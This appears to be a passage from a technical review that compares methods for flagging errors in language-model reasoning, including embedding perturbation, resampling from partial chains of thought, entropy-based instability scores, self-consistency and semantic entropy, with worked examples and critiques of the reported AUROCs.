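To test this more widely, Wen and colleagues chose 100 responses in which every step was correct but the model's repeated answers to the question often disagreed. They flagged risky sentences using the adversarial score, token entropy or TokUR, had the model rewrite each one ten times from the same preceding text, and counted how often the new sentence was wrong. When they flagged the top 10% of Llama's sentences on mathematics, the flagged sentence that failed most often was wrong in an average of 31% of rewrites with the adversarial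 score and 23% with token entropy or TokUR. For Qwen, the rates were 22% and 14%. The adversarial score's advantage was smaller when they flagged 20% of the sentences. The highest possible rate is unknown because rewriting every sentence would have taken too much computation.

They then tested whether flagging steps helps the model correct its answers. The model answered each question ten times. If more than 70% of the answers agreed, it kept the most common one. Otherwise, GPT-5.6 examined the flagged steps of one response that gave the most common answer and explained any new error it found. The original model then revised its work.

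On 100 precalculus problems, Llama's accuracy with majority voting alone was 43%. Revising the top 10% of steps raised this to 51% when the steps were ranked by the adversarial score, 46% by TokUR and 44% by token entropy. But when 20% of the steps were flagged, choosing the least probable tokens did as well as the adversarial score, at 54%. Much of the gain must come from GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than Llama. The score only helps select which steps GPT-5.6 revises, which matters most when it can revise very few.

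### Costs and limits

The scores take little time to compute. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, generating a response took 12.79 seconds on average. The adversarial score added 0.28 seconds and about 3 gigabytes of memory, and the random score added 0.90 seconds. Both require access to the model's embeddings, and the adversarial score also requires gradients, so customers can't compute either score for a commercial model that returns only text.

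The scores rank steps within one response, but they don't give the probability that a step is wrong. A score of 0.1 in one response may not mean the same as 0.1 in another, so an overseer can't rely on one threshold for all responses. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) gets a probability from a related measurement. The method pushes each token's final hidden state in the direction that makes the chosen token less likely, then trains a classifier to estimate, from how the model's predictions change, the probability that the answer is correct. But training the classifier requires labelled answers.

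Number formats could also affect the scores. Wen and colleagues timed the method in BF16. Rounding in that format would erase an adversarial step of 0.0001 to an embedding value just above 0.03. Du and colleagues measured a typical difference of 0.026 between scores in two 16-bit formats, which is larger than the drop for "At". Rounding probably doesn't explain a drop as large as the one for "left", but anyone who repeats the method should check it in FP32.

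The most serious limit is that the model may be wrong without being sensitive to perturbations. In one example, Qwen had to rank five vehicles by age. It correctly worked out that the tractor was the second oldest, then wrote that it was the second newest. The score rose slightly at the wrong word but was higher at several harmless ones. The method also does poorly on factual errors in biographies, which may come from missing knowledge rather than unstable reasoning.

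### Models that reason in hidden states

The methods so far apply to reasoning that a model writes out. Some experimental models instead use latent reasoning, in which they feed their last hidden state back in as the next input without choosing a token, and produce text only when they answer. In Coconut, a widely studied version, training gradually replaces written steps with hidden ones.

Choosing a token removes some noise. If the noise is too small to overcome the logit margin, the choice doesn't change, and the next step receives the same embedding as it would have without the noise. A latent model instead passes the hidden state to the next step with the noise still in it.

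Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, derive how much protection this gives. If the top token has probability p, its lead over the runner-up is at least ln(p/(1 − p)). That is 4.6 for a probability of 0.99, but only 0.4 for 0.6. For a latent model, they add up the noise from M steps, much as Li, Wu and colleagues did for chains of thought:

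expected squared error = (1 − L²ᴹ)/(1 − L²) × the squared error from one step's noise

Here L is the largest factor by which a step can stretch a difference. Over six steps, the multiplier is 1.3 if L is 0.5, 6 as L approaches 1, and 1,365 if L is 2. The formula gives an upper limit, since most differences grow by less than a factor of L, although Zou and colleagues present it as an equation.

They tested the idea on GSM8K with GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. As they increased the noise, accuracy with written reasoning stayed level up to a threshold and then fell sharply, while accuracy with Coconut declined from the start. On ProsQA, a set of logic problems that require searching for a path, noise reduced Coconut's accuracy much less than on GSM8K, perhaps because arithmetic needs more exact hidden states.

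Part of the contrast comes from where the noise was added. In the written-reasoning model, it entered just before the output, so it could do damage only by changing a token. In Coconut, it entered the state that the model feeds back. The filter is also less complete than the paper's theory implies. Jaca and colleagues found that noise inside the network can persist even when the text stays the same.

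*Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning* (2026) offers a fairer comparison, because it adds noise to the hidden states of both its own model and Coconut during reasoning. Its model writes out the tokens that seem most informative, especially numbers, and keeps the rest as hidden states. With Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, this model lost less accuracy under noise than Coconut did, so writing out even a few tokens appears to help.

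Latent reasoning isn't always so fragile. In *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026), noise made a latent trajectory almost perpendicular to the original, with a cosine similarity of 0.116. The share of programming problems solved fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%, although the model often wrote different code. The authors conclude that nearby latent trajectories lead to different but valid solutions. But the model may also barely rely on the latent trajectory to solve these problems. Swapping in the latent trajectory from an unrelated problem would help distinguish these explanations.

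The effect of noise also depends on where it is added. *CoLT* (2026) blurs pictures or adds spelling mistakes in the input to a model that answers questions about images, and finds that latent reasoning loses less accuracy than written reasoning. Choosing tokens offers little protection against noise in the input, because a model that misreads the question can write the mistake down and build on it.

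These accuracy tests don't show whether noise affects wrong runs more than right ones. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* compares the two in Coconut and another latent method, CODI, both built on the small GPT-2. In both models, adding noise of 0.01 or 0.1 to the input embeddings made wrong runs on GSM8K diverge more on average than right ones, relative to the size of their hidden states. The paper reports curves but no AUROC, so it is hard to tell how well divergence would identify individual errors. The problems also come from both the training and test sets, and right runs could look more stable if the models had partly memorised some of the training problems.

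### Whether true answers move more or less

For factual questions, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Shaking to Reveal* that an overseer distrust the answers that change least under perturbation. They argue that true answers depend closely on the input and so react strongly, while hallucinated answers, which sound plausible but are false, change relatively little. If wrong reasoning is instead more sensitive to noise, an overseer should distrust the answers that change most.

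Their method takes a question and the model's answer, then adds a prompt asking whether the answer is true. It runs this text through the model twice, once with an extra sentence, called the "noise prompt", after the answer. The model writes this sentence itself, with instructions to change the style but not the meaning, and a small trained network then adjusts the sentence's embeddings. A second trained network, the encoder, converts the hidden states from a middle layer into vectors. The score is the cosine distance between the vectors from the two runs, and a larger distance counts as evidence that the answer is true.

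With Llama-3-8B, the method had an average AUROC of 0.75 on four sets of questions. But this doesn't show that true answers naturally move more, because the training itself pushes them apart. Luo and colleagues use 100 labelled answers to train the two networks, with these penalties:

- for a true answer, max(0, similarity − 0.3)
- for a hallucinated answer, max(0, 0.7 − similarity)

The networks therefore learn to make the two vectors differ when the answer is true and match when it is false. Without the encoder, the average AUROC fell to 0.66, though that version still used the trained noise prompt.

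Luo and colleagues tried to check the direction by swapping the two thresholds, which lowered the average AUROC to 0.68. But according to the printed formulas, the swap changes the penalties to max(0, similarity − 0.7) for true answers and max(0, 0.3 − similarity) for false ones, so training still pushes true answers to move and false ones to stay put, only less strictly. Swapping the labels would reverse the direction. If that worked equally well, the direction would be a product of training and not a property of the model.

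*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about facts, associating them with flat regions and stubborn errors with sharp ones. It adds noise to the embeddings and uses gradients to measure sensitivity. Its default noise is more than 14 times the size of the original embeddings for Llama-3-8B, but performance changed by less than 2% when the noise was a hundred times smaller, so the result doesn't depend on such a large disturbance. One of its datasets is TriviaQA, which Luo and colleagues also used, so the difference between reasoning problems and factual questions doesn't fully explain the conflict.

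The methods differ in what they change and what they measure:

| Method | What changes | What it measures | Which answers or steps should move more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Embeddings of the prompt and response | Log-probability of each written token | Wrong or fragile steps |
| *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* | Embeddings of the input | Hidden states during latent reasoning | Wrong runs |
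| *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* | Embeddings | Gradient sensitivity | Errors |
| Luo and colleagues | An added sentence, adjusted by training | Trained encoding of a middle layer | True answers |

Both results can be right, because a hidden state can change a lot without affecting the output. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the model answers "yes" if the first is positive. For a true answer, a perturbation changes the state from (3, 0) to (3, 3). The cosine distance is 0.29, but the output stays the same because the first number is still 3. For a false answer, the state changes from (0.2, 3) to (−0.2, 3). The distance is only 0.009, but the output flips. Luo and colleagues' measure would rate the true answer as more sensitive, while a measure based on the output would rate the false one as more sensitive.

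Which answer looks more sensitive to noise can also depend on whether we measure the change in probability or in log-probability. Luo and colleagues first motivate their method with the change in the probability that the model calls an answer true. If noise lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.75 for a true answer and from 0.10 to 0.05 for a false one, the true answer loses more probability (0.20 against 0.05), but the false answer loses more log-probability (0.69 against 0.24).

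Some wrong answers resist large changes. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) replaced a hidden state in runs that had hallucinated with one from a correct run on the same prompt. This corrected 8 of 24 runs (33%), compared with 10% when the model simply tried again, so most of the hallucinations survived a change much larger than noise. This is compatible with the finding that errors lie in sharp regions, because noise can noticeably shift a wrong token's probability without changing the choice if that token leads by a wide margin.

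The evidence that wrong reasoning steps are more sensitive is stronger, because Wen and colleagues found this without training anything to produce that result. It is still unclear whether wrong factual answers are more or less sensitive than correct ones. A direct test would apply both kinds of perturbation to the same labelled answers, with no trained networks, and record both the hidden states and the token probabilities. Until that is done, anyone who uses a sensitivity score should check its direction on labelled answers from the same model and task. If the direction is wrong, an AUROC of 0.75 becomes 0.25, and the overseer will mostly be checking correct answers.

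## Resampling partway through and reading instability from one run

Researchers can also look for weak steps without changing any numbers inside the model. They stop a chain of thought at several points, have the model finish it many times from each point, and compare the final answers. If the answers shift sharply between two points, the text between them probably determined the outcome. This requires only a model that will continue a partly written answer, but analysing one run can take hundreds of continuations. Scoring a single run from its token probabilities takes much less computation, but the score reflects uncertainty far more than change.

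### Continuing from a partial chain

In this example, a model writes 200 tokens of reasoning and answers 6, but the right answer is 8. The experimenter cuts the reasoning off at several points, keeps the text before each cut, and generates 20 continuations from it.

| Tokens kept | Continuations answering 8 | Answering 6 | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 6 | 3 |
| 50 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
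| 150 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the stability of a partial chain of thought as the share of continuations that reach the original run's answer, and its potential as the share that reach the right answer. Between tokens 50 and 100, stability rises from 30% to 85% and potential falls from 60% to 10%, so the mistake is probably there. An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can still measure stability.

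Each share is an estimate. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points with 20 continuations and about 4 with the 128 that Bachmann and colleagues use.

Stability tends to rise along a run even if the reasoning isn't getting better. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer 8 or 6 until it reaches a step that changes the chance of 8 to either 80% or 20%, each half the time. Of the runs that end in 8, four in five had an 80% chance of 8 after the step, so their average stability rises from 50% to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. Runs that end in 6 show the same rise. A fair comparison between right and wrong answers therefore has to use the same stopping point for both.

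Individual runs are much less regular than the average. Bachmann and colleagues tested six models on AIME 2024 and looked at correct runs on problems that the model sometimes failed. Potential rose steadily in only 15 to 45% of these runs, depending on the model. The steps that raise potential aren't always the ones that look hard. In a problem about a walk with a coffee stop, potential rose little when a Qwen2.5 model solved a pair of equations for the walking speed, but much more when the model used that speed to work out the length of the stop.

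### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) used an earlier, finer-grained version of the method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They started from one answer by GPT-3.5. At each position in the answer, they tried up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. A forking token is one whose replacement greatly changes the distribution of answers.

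In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972 as the first step of a longer question. Up to token 34, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", and the continuations switched to Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June 1967. By the end of the text, the model was almost certain of the wrong answer, so its confidence in the last token did not show that the outcome had been uncertain earlier. Forks can also occur at tokens that look trivial. In one GSM8K problem, the answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

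To count sudden changes, Bigelow and colleagues measured how far the distribution of answers at each position had moved from the distribution at the start. They fitted the resulting curve with straight segments, allowing jumps between segments. They found at least one jump in 27% of GSM8K answers, 43% of answers to general-knowledge questions, and none of the answers to a simple coin-flipping task. Each figure comes from only about 30 questions.

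They also estimated the chance that a run survives, meaning that it finishes without sampling a token that would have greatly changed the distribution of answers. Small risks add up over a long run, so with a 1% risk per token, only 37% of 100-token runs would survive. (The paper's formula is one minus the product of the per-token chances, which would make survival rise with length. The plotted curves fall, so this is probably a misprint.) Average survival ranged from 13% on the general-knowledge questions to 33% on a set of algebra problems.

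These figures may exaggerate the instability. According to the paper, the method weights each continuation by its probability. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so a simple count would be enough. With the extra weight, a single continuation can dominate the result. If every token in one 100-token continuation has a probability of 0.9 and every token in another has 0.8, the first counts about 130,000 times as much. The distribution could then jump from one position to the next by chance.

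The analysis took about a million tokens per answer, at a cost of about $2 with GPT-3.5.

### Following the distribution of answers

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, use a coarser grid. They stop a run every 16 tokens and generate 16 continuations from each point. They applied this to sixteen open models and four sets of mathematics and science questions, and described each run with four kinds of measure:

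- Exploration is the effective number of answers in contention, calculated as the exponential of the entropy. Two answers with 50% each count as 2, and a split of 90% to 10% counts as 1.4.
- Revision is how often the leading answer changes, and how often an earlier leader returns.
- Motion is how much probability moves between answers from one stopping point to the next.
- Commitment is the earliest point after which one answer keeps at least 80% of the continuations.

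Entropy alone would miss some of this instability, because a run can switch answers and end with the same entropy it started with. For example, entropy is the same whether 90% of the continuations answer 12 and 10% answer 18, or the reverse.

The trajectories also show different kinds of failure. In some wrong runs, the right answer never leads. In others, it leads at the start and then loses its lead, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call an escape. In a third kind, the right answer leads at the end but the run happens to produce another one. Sampling more answers and taking the most common one would help with the third kind but not with the first.

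Combinations of model and task with high accuracy had fewer changes of leader, less motion and earlier commitment than average. Sampling noise probably explains part of this pattern. If two answers were equally likely throughout a run, the measured leader would still change at about 64% of steps with 16 continuations per point, counting ties as changes, and measured motion would average 0.14 per step. A model that is nearly certain of its answer produces almost no such noise. Accurate models are usually more certain, so they would look steadier even if reasoning never shifted any model's answers. Drawing two separate sets of continuations from the same stopping point would show how much of the apparent movement is noise, as reruns do for rewording.

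For a run of K tokens, with a stop every s tokens and N continuations per stop, the method needs this many continuations:

N × (K/s + 1), with K/s rounded up

A 240-token run needs 256 continuations, or about 31,000 tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces. A 10,000-token run needs about 50 million tokens, because a longer run has more stops and longer continuations. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues leave open whether the trajectories can improve the prediction of errors.

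### Whether right answers are more stable

Bachmann and colleagues found that right answers are not always more stable than wrong ones, and that a model can settle on a wrong answer very early in its reasoning. Their evidence is a set of example curves, which show that this happens but not how often.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each chain of thought after 75% of its tokens, regenerated the rest once and measured how often the same answer came back. They tested five reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-level science problems. Right answers came back more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, but the gap varied widely.

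| Model and problems | Right answers that came back | Wrong answers that came back | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, science | 55.4% | 14.0% | 0.71 |
| Nemotron2-9B, science | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.54 |

Each answer is either repeated or not, so the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the repeat rates for right and wrong answers. For the first row, that is 0.5 + (0.955 − 0.617)/2, or 0.67. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its right answers on AIME, but also most of its wrong ones.

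These AUROCs compare answers to the same problem, so a score that only tracks problem difficulty won't do well. But Iwase and colleagues therefore had to leave out problems that a model always got wrong. Stable errors are probably most common on those problems, so the true share of errors that survive regeneration may be higher than the table suggests. A cut at 75% also keeps any mistake made before that point.

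*The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) reports that when continuations from a partial chain largely agreed, the answer was wrong in only 63 of 2,912 cases, or 2.2%. This is the share of stable answers that are wrong. Iwase and colleagues report the share of wrong answers that are stable, which can be much higher for the same model. For example, if a model gets 950 of 1,000 problems right, and 95% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones are stable, then about 900 right answers and 20 wrong ones are stable. Only 2.2% of the stable answers are wrong. On easy problems, an overseer who trusts stable answers will rarely be misled but will still miss many of the mistakes.

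The 63 stable errors did follow a recognisable pattern. A tenth of the way into the reasoning, only 33% of continuations agreed, compared with 85% for the right answers, and agreement then rose and fell before peaking late. A filter based on this pattern removed 74% of the wrong answers and kept 89% of the right ones. Because it would discard about 313 right answers along with 47 wrong ones, it is better suited to choosing which answers to check than which to reject.

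The same paper also perturbed the partial chains directly. Replacing 30% of the tokens in the first tenth of the reasoning with random ones lowered agreement by only 2.8 percentage points. This may mean the model had already settled on an answer, as the paper argues. But the model could also have ignored the damaged text and started again from the question, since it still had 90% of its reasoning to write.

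A correct answer can be fragile too. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) studied chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had reached a correct answer within the first 2,048 tokens, and generated four new continuations from that point. The answer survived in 98.0% of continuations when the original chain had ended correctly, but in only 47.9% when the original chain had gone on to lose it. The second figure comes from just 12 chains, although an earlier test with eight continuations gave 50.0%. The risk of losing a correct answer therefore seems concentrated in a few fragile chains, which resampling can identify before the answer is lost.

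### Scoring a single run

Chen and colleagues avoid resampling altogether. At each step they record the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens, rescale them to add up to 1, and calculate

instability = D + H

H is the entropy of the current step's probabilities. D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between those probabilities and the previous step's, which measures how different the two distributions are. It is the average of the two distributions' Kullback-Leibler divergences from their mean. A run's score is its highest instability at any step.

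Suppose the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at one step, and gives the same two tokens 0.5 each at the next. The average distribution is (0.7, 0.3), and the two divergences from it are

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.116

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.087

D is their average, 0.10. H is ln 2, or 0.69, so the instability is 0.79. Most of it comes from the entropy.

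Chen and colleagues' AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 comes from the first 300 problems of GSM8K, with two models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.72 across six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, depending on the model and the number of token probabilities used. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the range was 0.57 to 0.68. Each model answered each problem once, so identifying hard problems can raise these AUROCs, unlike the figures from Iwase and colleagues.

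The results on the 300 problems are hard to interpret. Llama-3.2-1B solved only 12.3% of them under greedy decoding, but 43.4% of the full set, which includes the same 300. To reach that overall figure, it would have had to solve 53% of the others, so the two tests probably used different settings. The gap may be because the smaller test stopped every answer after 128 tokens, which would make long solutions count as wrong. The instability score could then perform well partly by detecting problems that need long solutions.

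Run length could also affect the full-set result, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high peak. When Chen and colleagues counted only the first 50 tokens, the AUROC on the full set fell to between 0.57 and 0.65. Some of that drop may come from discarding real information later in the run.

On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the score had an AUROC of 0.054, meaning that right answers nearly always had higher instability than wrong ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to stable errors. But the model got only about eight of 300 questions right (2.7%), while guessing among four options would give 25%. Many of the "errors" were probably answers in a form that the scoring rule didn't recognise, so the reversal is weak evidence about how the model reasons.

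### Whether the score measures change

Chen and colleagues' controls suggest that the dynamic part of their score contributes almost nothing, although they describe the score as a measure of dynamic instability. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.2-1B on the 300 GSM8K problems with greedy decoding.

| Score | Whole run | First 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Highest D + H | 0.657 | 0.664 |
| Highest entropy (H) | 0.650 | 0.648 |
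| Largest change in entropy | 0.563 | 0.544 |
| Highest divergence (D) | 0.511 | 0.418 |
| Highest D + H after shuffling the steps | 0.652 | 0.641 |

Entropy alone does nearly as well as the full score, and divergence alone is no better than guessing. Shuffling the steps lowers the AUROC for the whole run by only 0.005. The order seems to matter slightly more in the first 50 tokens, but the 95% interval for the unshuffled score there is wide, from 0.55 to 0.77.

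Divergence probably fails because consecutive steps predict different positions in a sentence. When a model writes "New York", all the probability may be on "New" at one step and on "York" at the next. The two distributions then don't overlap, so D reaches its maximum of 0.69 even though the model was certain at both steps. Nearly every run will contain such a step, so the highest D will be almost the same for all of them. Chen and colleagues observed this and suggest that recording only the top 50 tokens may be the cause, but the "New York" example would give the same result with the whole vocabulary.

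The method also measures uncertainty rather than sensitivity, because it perturbs nothing. High entropy often goes with a small logit margin, but a model can be unsure how to begin a sentence without being unsure what to conclude, as Wen and colleagues' example of "At" and "After" showed. Peak entropy is still a useful warning, since it needs only one run and no access to the network's internals.

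Chen and colleagues' category of stable-but-wrong errors has the same limitation. They label a wrong run stable if its score is among the lowest fifth of all runs, without resampling or perturbing it. The size of the category therefore depends on the cutoff. With 300 runs and about 37 right answers, the lowest fifth is 60 runs, so at least 23 of them have to be wrong, however well the score measures instability.

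### Early peaks and early mistakes

The timing of peak instability seems more informative. In a separate test of 100 Llama-3.2-1B runs on GSM8K, Chen and colleagues compared accuracy by when instability peaked.

| Position of the peak | Runs | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 26 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 10 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 2 | 14% |

They suggest that a model has time to recover from early instability but not from late instability. The late group is so small that three more right answers would have raised its accuracy to 36%. But the trend persisted when they looked for the peak only within the first 50 tokens, where accuracy fell from 54% for the earliest peaks to 28% for the latest.

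But an early peak can occur without a mistake or a recovery. A model can often begin a solution in several equally good ways, so entropy may be high at the start of almost any run. If the peak is early, no later step was more uncertain than the opening, and a run whose entropy stays low after the opening is more likely to be right. Demonstrating recovery would require finding an error in the early steps and showing that the model corrected it.

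Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, found that actual errors tend to begin early. They split competition mathematics solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into steps. Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each step was valid, and people checked its judgments. More than 85% of the transitions from a valid step to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the solution. Entropy rose sharply at these points.

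This appears to contradict the idea that early instability is harmless because the two papers calculate different proportions. Chen and colleagues calculate how many runs with an early peak fail, while Zhu and colleagues calculate how many errors occur early. In Chen and colleagues' data, runs with an early peak fail less often than runs with a late one, but they are so common that they make up half of the failures. Of the 62 failed runs, 31 had a peak in the first quarter and only 12 had one in the second half.

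The 85% figure also depends on how long the model keeps writing. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong solutions are much longer than right ones, mostly because the model continues to build on the error. A mistake at token 1,500 is halfway through a 3,000-token solution, but only 19% of the way through an 8,000-token one. Measuring the position in tokens from the start would avoid this problem.

Zhu and colleagues then resampled failed solutions from the last valid step. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. They conclude that many failures come from an unlucky choice rather than missing knowledge. This is plausible, but the result needs a comparison with the same number of fresh attempts from the original question. If those succeed just as often, the valid steps didn't help, and the 20% only reflects the model's ordinary chance of solving the problem.

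Their method for preventing such failures, GUARD, generates three short continuations when entropy is unusually high at the start of a new step. Two of them begin with a phrase such as "Wait", and GUARD keeps whichever of the three has the lowest average entropy. A second component ends the reasoning if the model writes "Wait" after using 80% of its token limit. GUARD raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the second component, accuracy was 53.0%, only 1.7 points above the original model. Most of the gain therefore depends on making the model stop and answer in time, so the result is weak evidence that entropy peaks identify the steps worth correcting.

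## Comparing stability scores with self-consistency and semantic entropy

Self-consistency and semantic entropy both sample several answers to a question and measure how much the answers agree. An overseer who can run a model several times can therefore get a warning without computing exponents or gradients, or having access to the model's internals. A new stability score is worth computing only if it beats these methods, needs much less compute or catches errors that they miss.

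### Counting votes and counting meanings

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced self-consistency to raise accuracy. The model answers a question m times with random sampling, and software extracts the final answer a(i) from each output and picks the most common one:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ 1(a(i) = a)

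Here 1(…) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The model's greedy solution subtracts only the first 20 miles and puts the stops 40 miles apart. Two sampled solutions reach the right answer, 25, by different routes. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

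The vote also provides a measure of confidence:

self-consistency = votes for the most common answer / m

Wang and colleagues found that this share correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K and proposed using it to estimate uncertainty. Weighting each vote by the model's length-adjusted probability for the solution gave 74.1% accuracy, almost the same as counting all votes equally, because those probabilities were nearly equal.

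It is easy to decide whether two numbers match, but harder with sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, group sentences by meaning. A smaller language model checks whether two answers entail each other in the context of the question, and if they do, both go into the same cluster c. The probability of a meaning, p(c), is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in its cluster, and

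semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version that needs only the text of the answers, because it replaces p(c) with the share of samples in each cluster. They also corrected the estimate of the sum by weighting each cluster by its probability. As printed, the 2023 estimator averages −ln p(c) over the clusters with equal weights, which would give 1.20 instead of 0.33 in the second Paris case.

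Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set, using ten samples per question and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the entropy of the exact wording and 0.70 for P(True), which prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true. One of the question sets was SVAMP, so the test included some simple arithmetic.

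### Ten samples scored both ways

When a question has a short, exact answer, outputs with the same answer belong to the same cluster. The cluster sizes are then the vote counts, and discrete semantic entropy is the entropy of the vote distribution. The table shows the scores for four possible vote distributions among ten samples.

| Votes | Self-consistency | Entropy of the vote | Chance that two new samples disagree |
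|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 46% |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 | 48% |
| 6, 4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 48% |

Self-consistency depends only on the leading answer's share of the vote, while entropy also depends on how the other votes split, so the two can rank questions differently. The 6–4 vote is the riskiest of the four by self-consistency, but by entropy it is safer than either vote whose leading answer got 7. When questions have only two possible answers, each score determines the other, so both rank the questions identically and have the same AUROC.

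The connection also holds for longer answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, describe self-consistency as the probability of the largest cluster of meanings. They estimate it by comparing each sample with the greedy answer, which takes fewer comparisons than clustering all the samples.

Self-consistency and semantic entropy already measure sensitivity to one perturbation, a change of random seed. The last column of the table is a flip rate, assuming that the ten votes reflect the model's true probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that also depend on irrelevant details such as the seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly named KRAS G12C and sometimes named G12D instead. It is well established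 that instability predicts some errors, but it is less clear whether perturbing the prompt, the embeddings or the hidden states reveals errors that resampling misses.

Such errors might fall in the first row of the table, where ten identical wrong answers get the same perfect scores as ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

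### Direct comparisons

Resampling has done better than rewording in the few tests that include both. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, LaMDA-137B solved 17.1% of GSM8K problems without voting. Voting over 40 orderings of the prompt's worked examples raised this to 19.2%, and voting over 40 samples raised it to 27.7%. That experiment measured accuracy rather than error detection, but Wu, Jiang and Aragam found that agreement across reruns also predicted correctness slightly better than agreement across paraphrases.

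Wen and colleagues provide the main comparison for perturbed embeddings. They tested their scores, which measure how much noise changes each token's probability, against Graph Uncertainty, which samples several responses and checks how consistently each statement appears in them. In one test, they asked three models for biographies of celebrities and scored how well each method picked out the false claims. In the other, they compared how well the methods found the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning.

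| Task | Graph Uncertainty | Embedding perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies (AUROC) | 0.78 to 0.89 | 0.58 to 0.68 |
| First wrong step among the top 10% of sentences | 15 to 31% | 28 to 45% |

A model that hasn't learned somebody's birth date may spread its probability over many dates, so resampling produces a different date each time. But nothing in the preceding text determines the date, so a small change to that text's embeddings may not shift the probabilities much. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that false claims often have little connection to the text before them.

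In reasoning, Graph Uncertainty doesn't distinguish an original error from the later errors it causes. If the third sentence of a solution contains an incorrect 6, the later sentences that use the 6 will also be missing from most of the other samples, so Graph Uncertainty flags them all.

Wen and colleagues' revision test combined the two approaches, using self-consistency (0.7 or less) to pick out doubtful responses and perturbation to find the weak step. This is sensible, but it misses an error that the model repeats in eight of ten samples, because a self-consistency of 0.8 is above the cutoff. Their main test didn't select responses by self-consistency, so it probably included some such errors. Splitting its results by how often the model repeated its answer would show whether perturbation can find the mistake in a stable but wrong response. Neither test shows whether perturbation predicts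 a wrong final answer better than semantic entropy does.

Scores that track entropy through a response have mostly been compared with weaker baselines. *EDIS* (2026) looks for spikes and rebounds in token entropy, and reports 60.6% overall accuracy, against 51.7% for self-certainty and 50.9% for sequence entropy. Both baselines use only token probabilities, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with voting across sampled answers.

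*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) describes a method that samples five answers after each reasoning step and calculates their entropy. The method classifies a chain of thought as reliable only if this entropy never rises. Keeping only those chains, 73.7% of the total, raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points when chains were selected by their entropy at the final step and 2.6 when they were selected by length.

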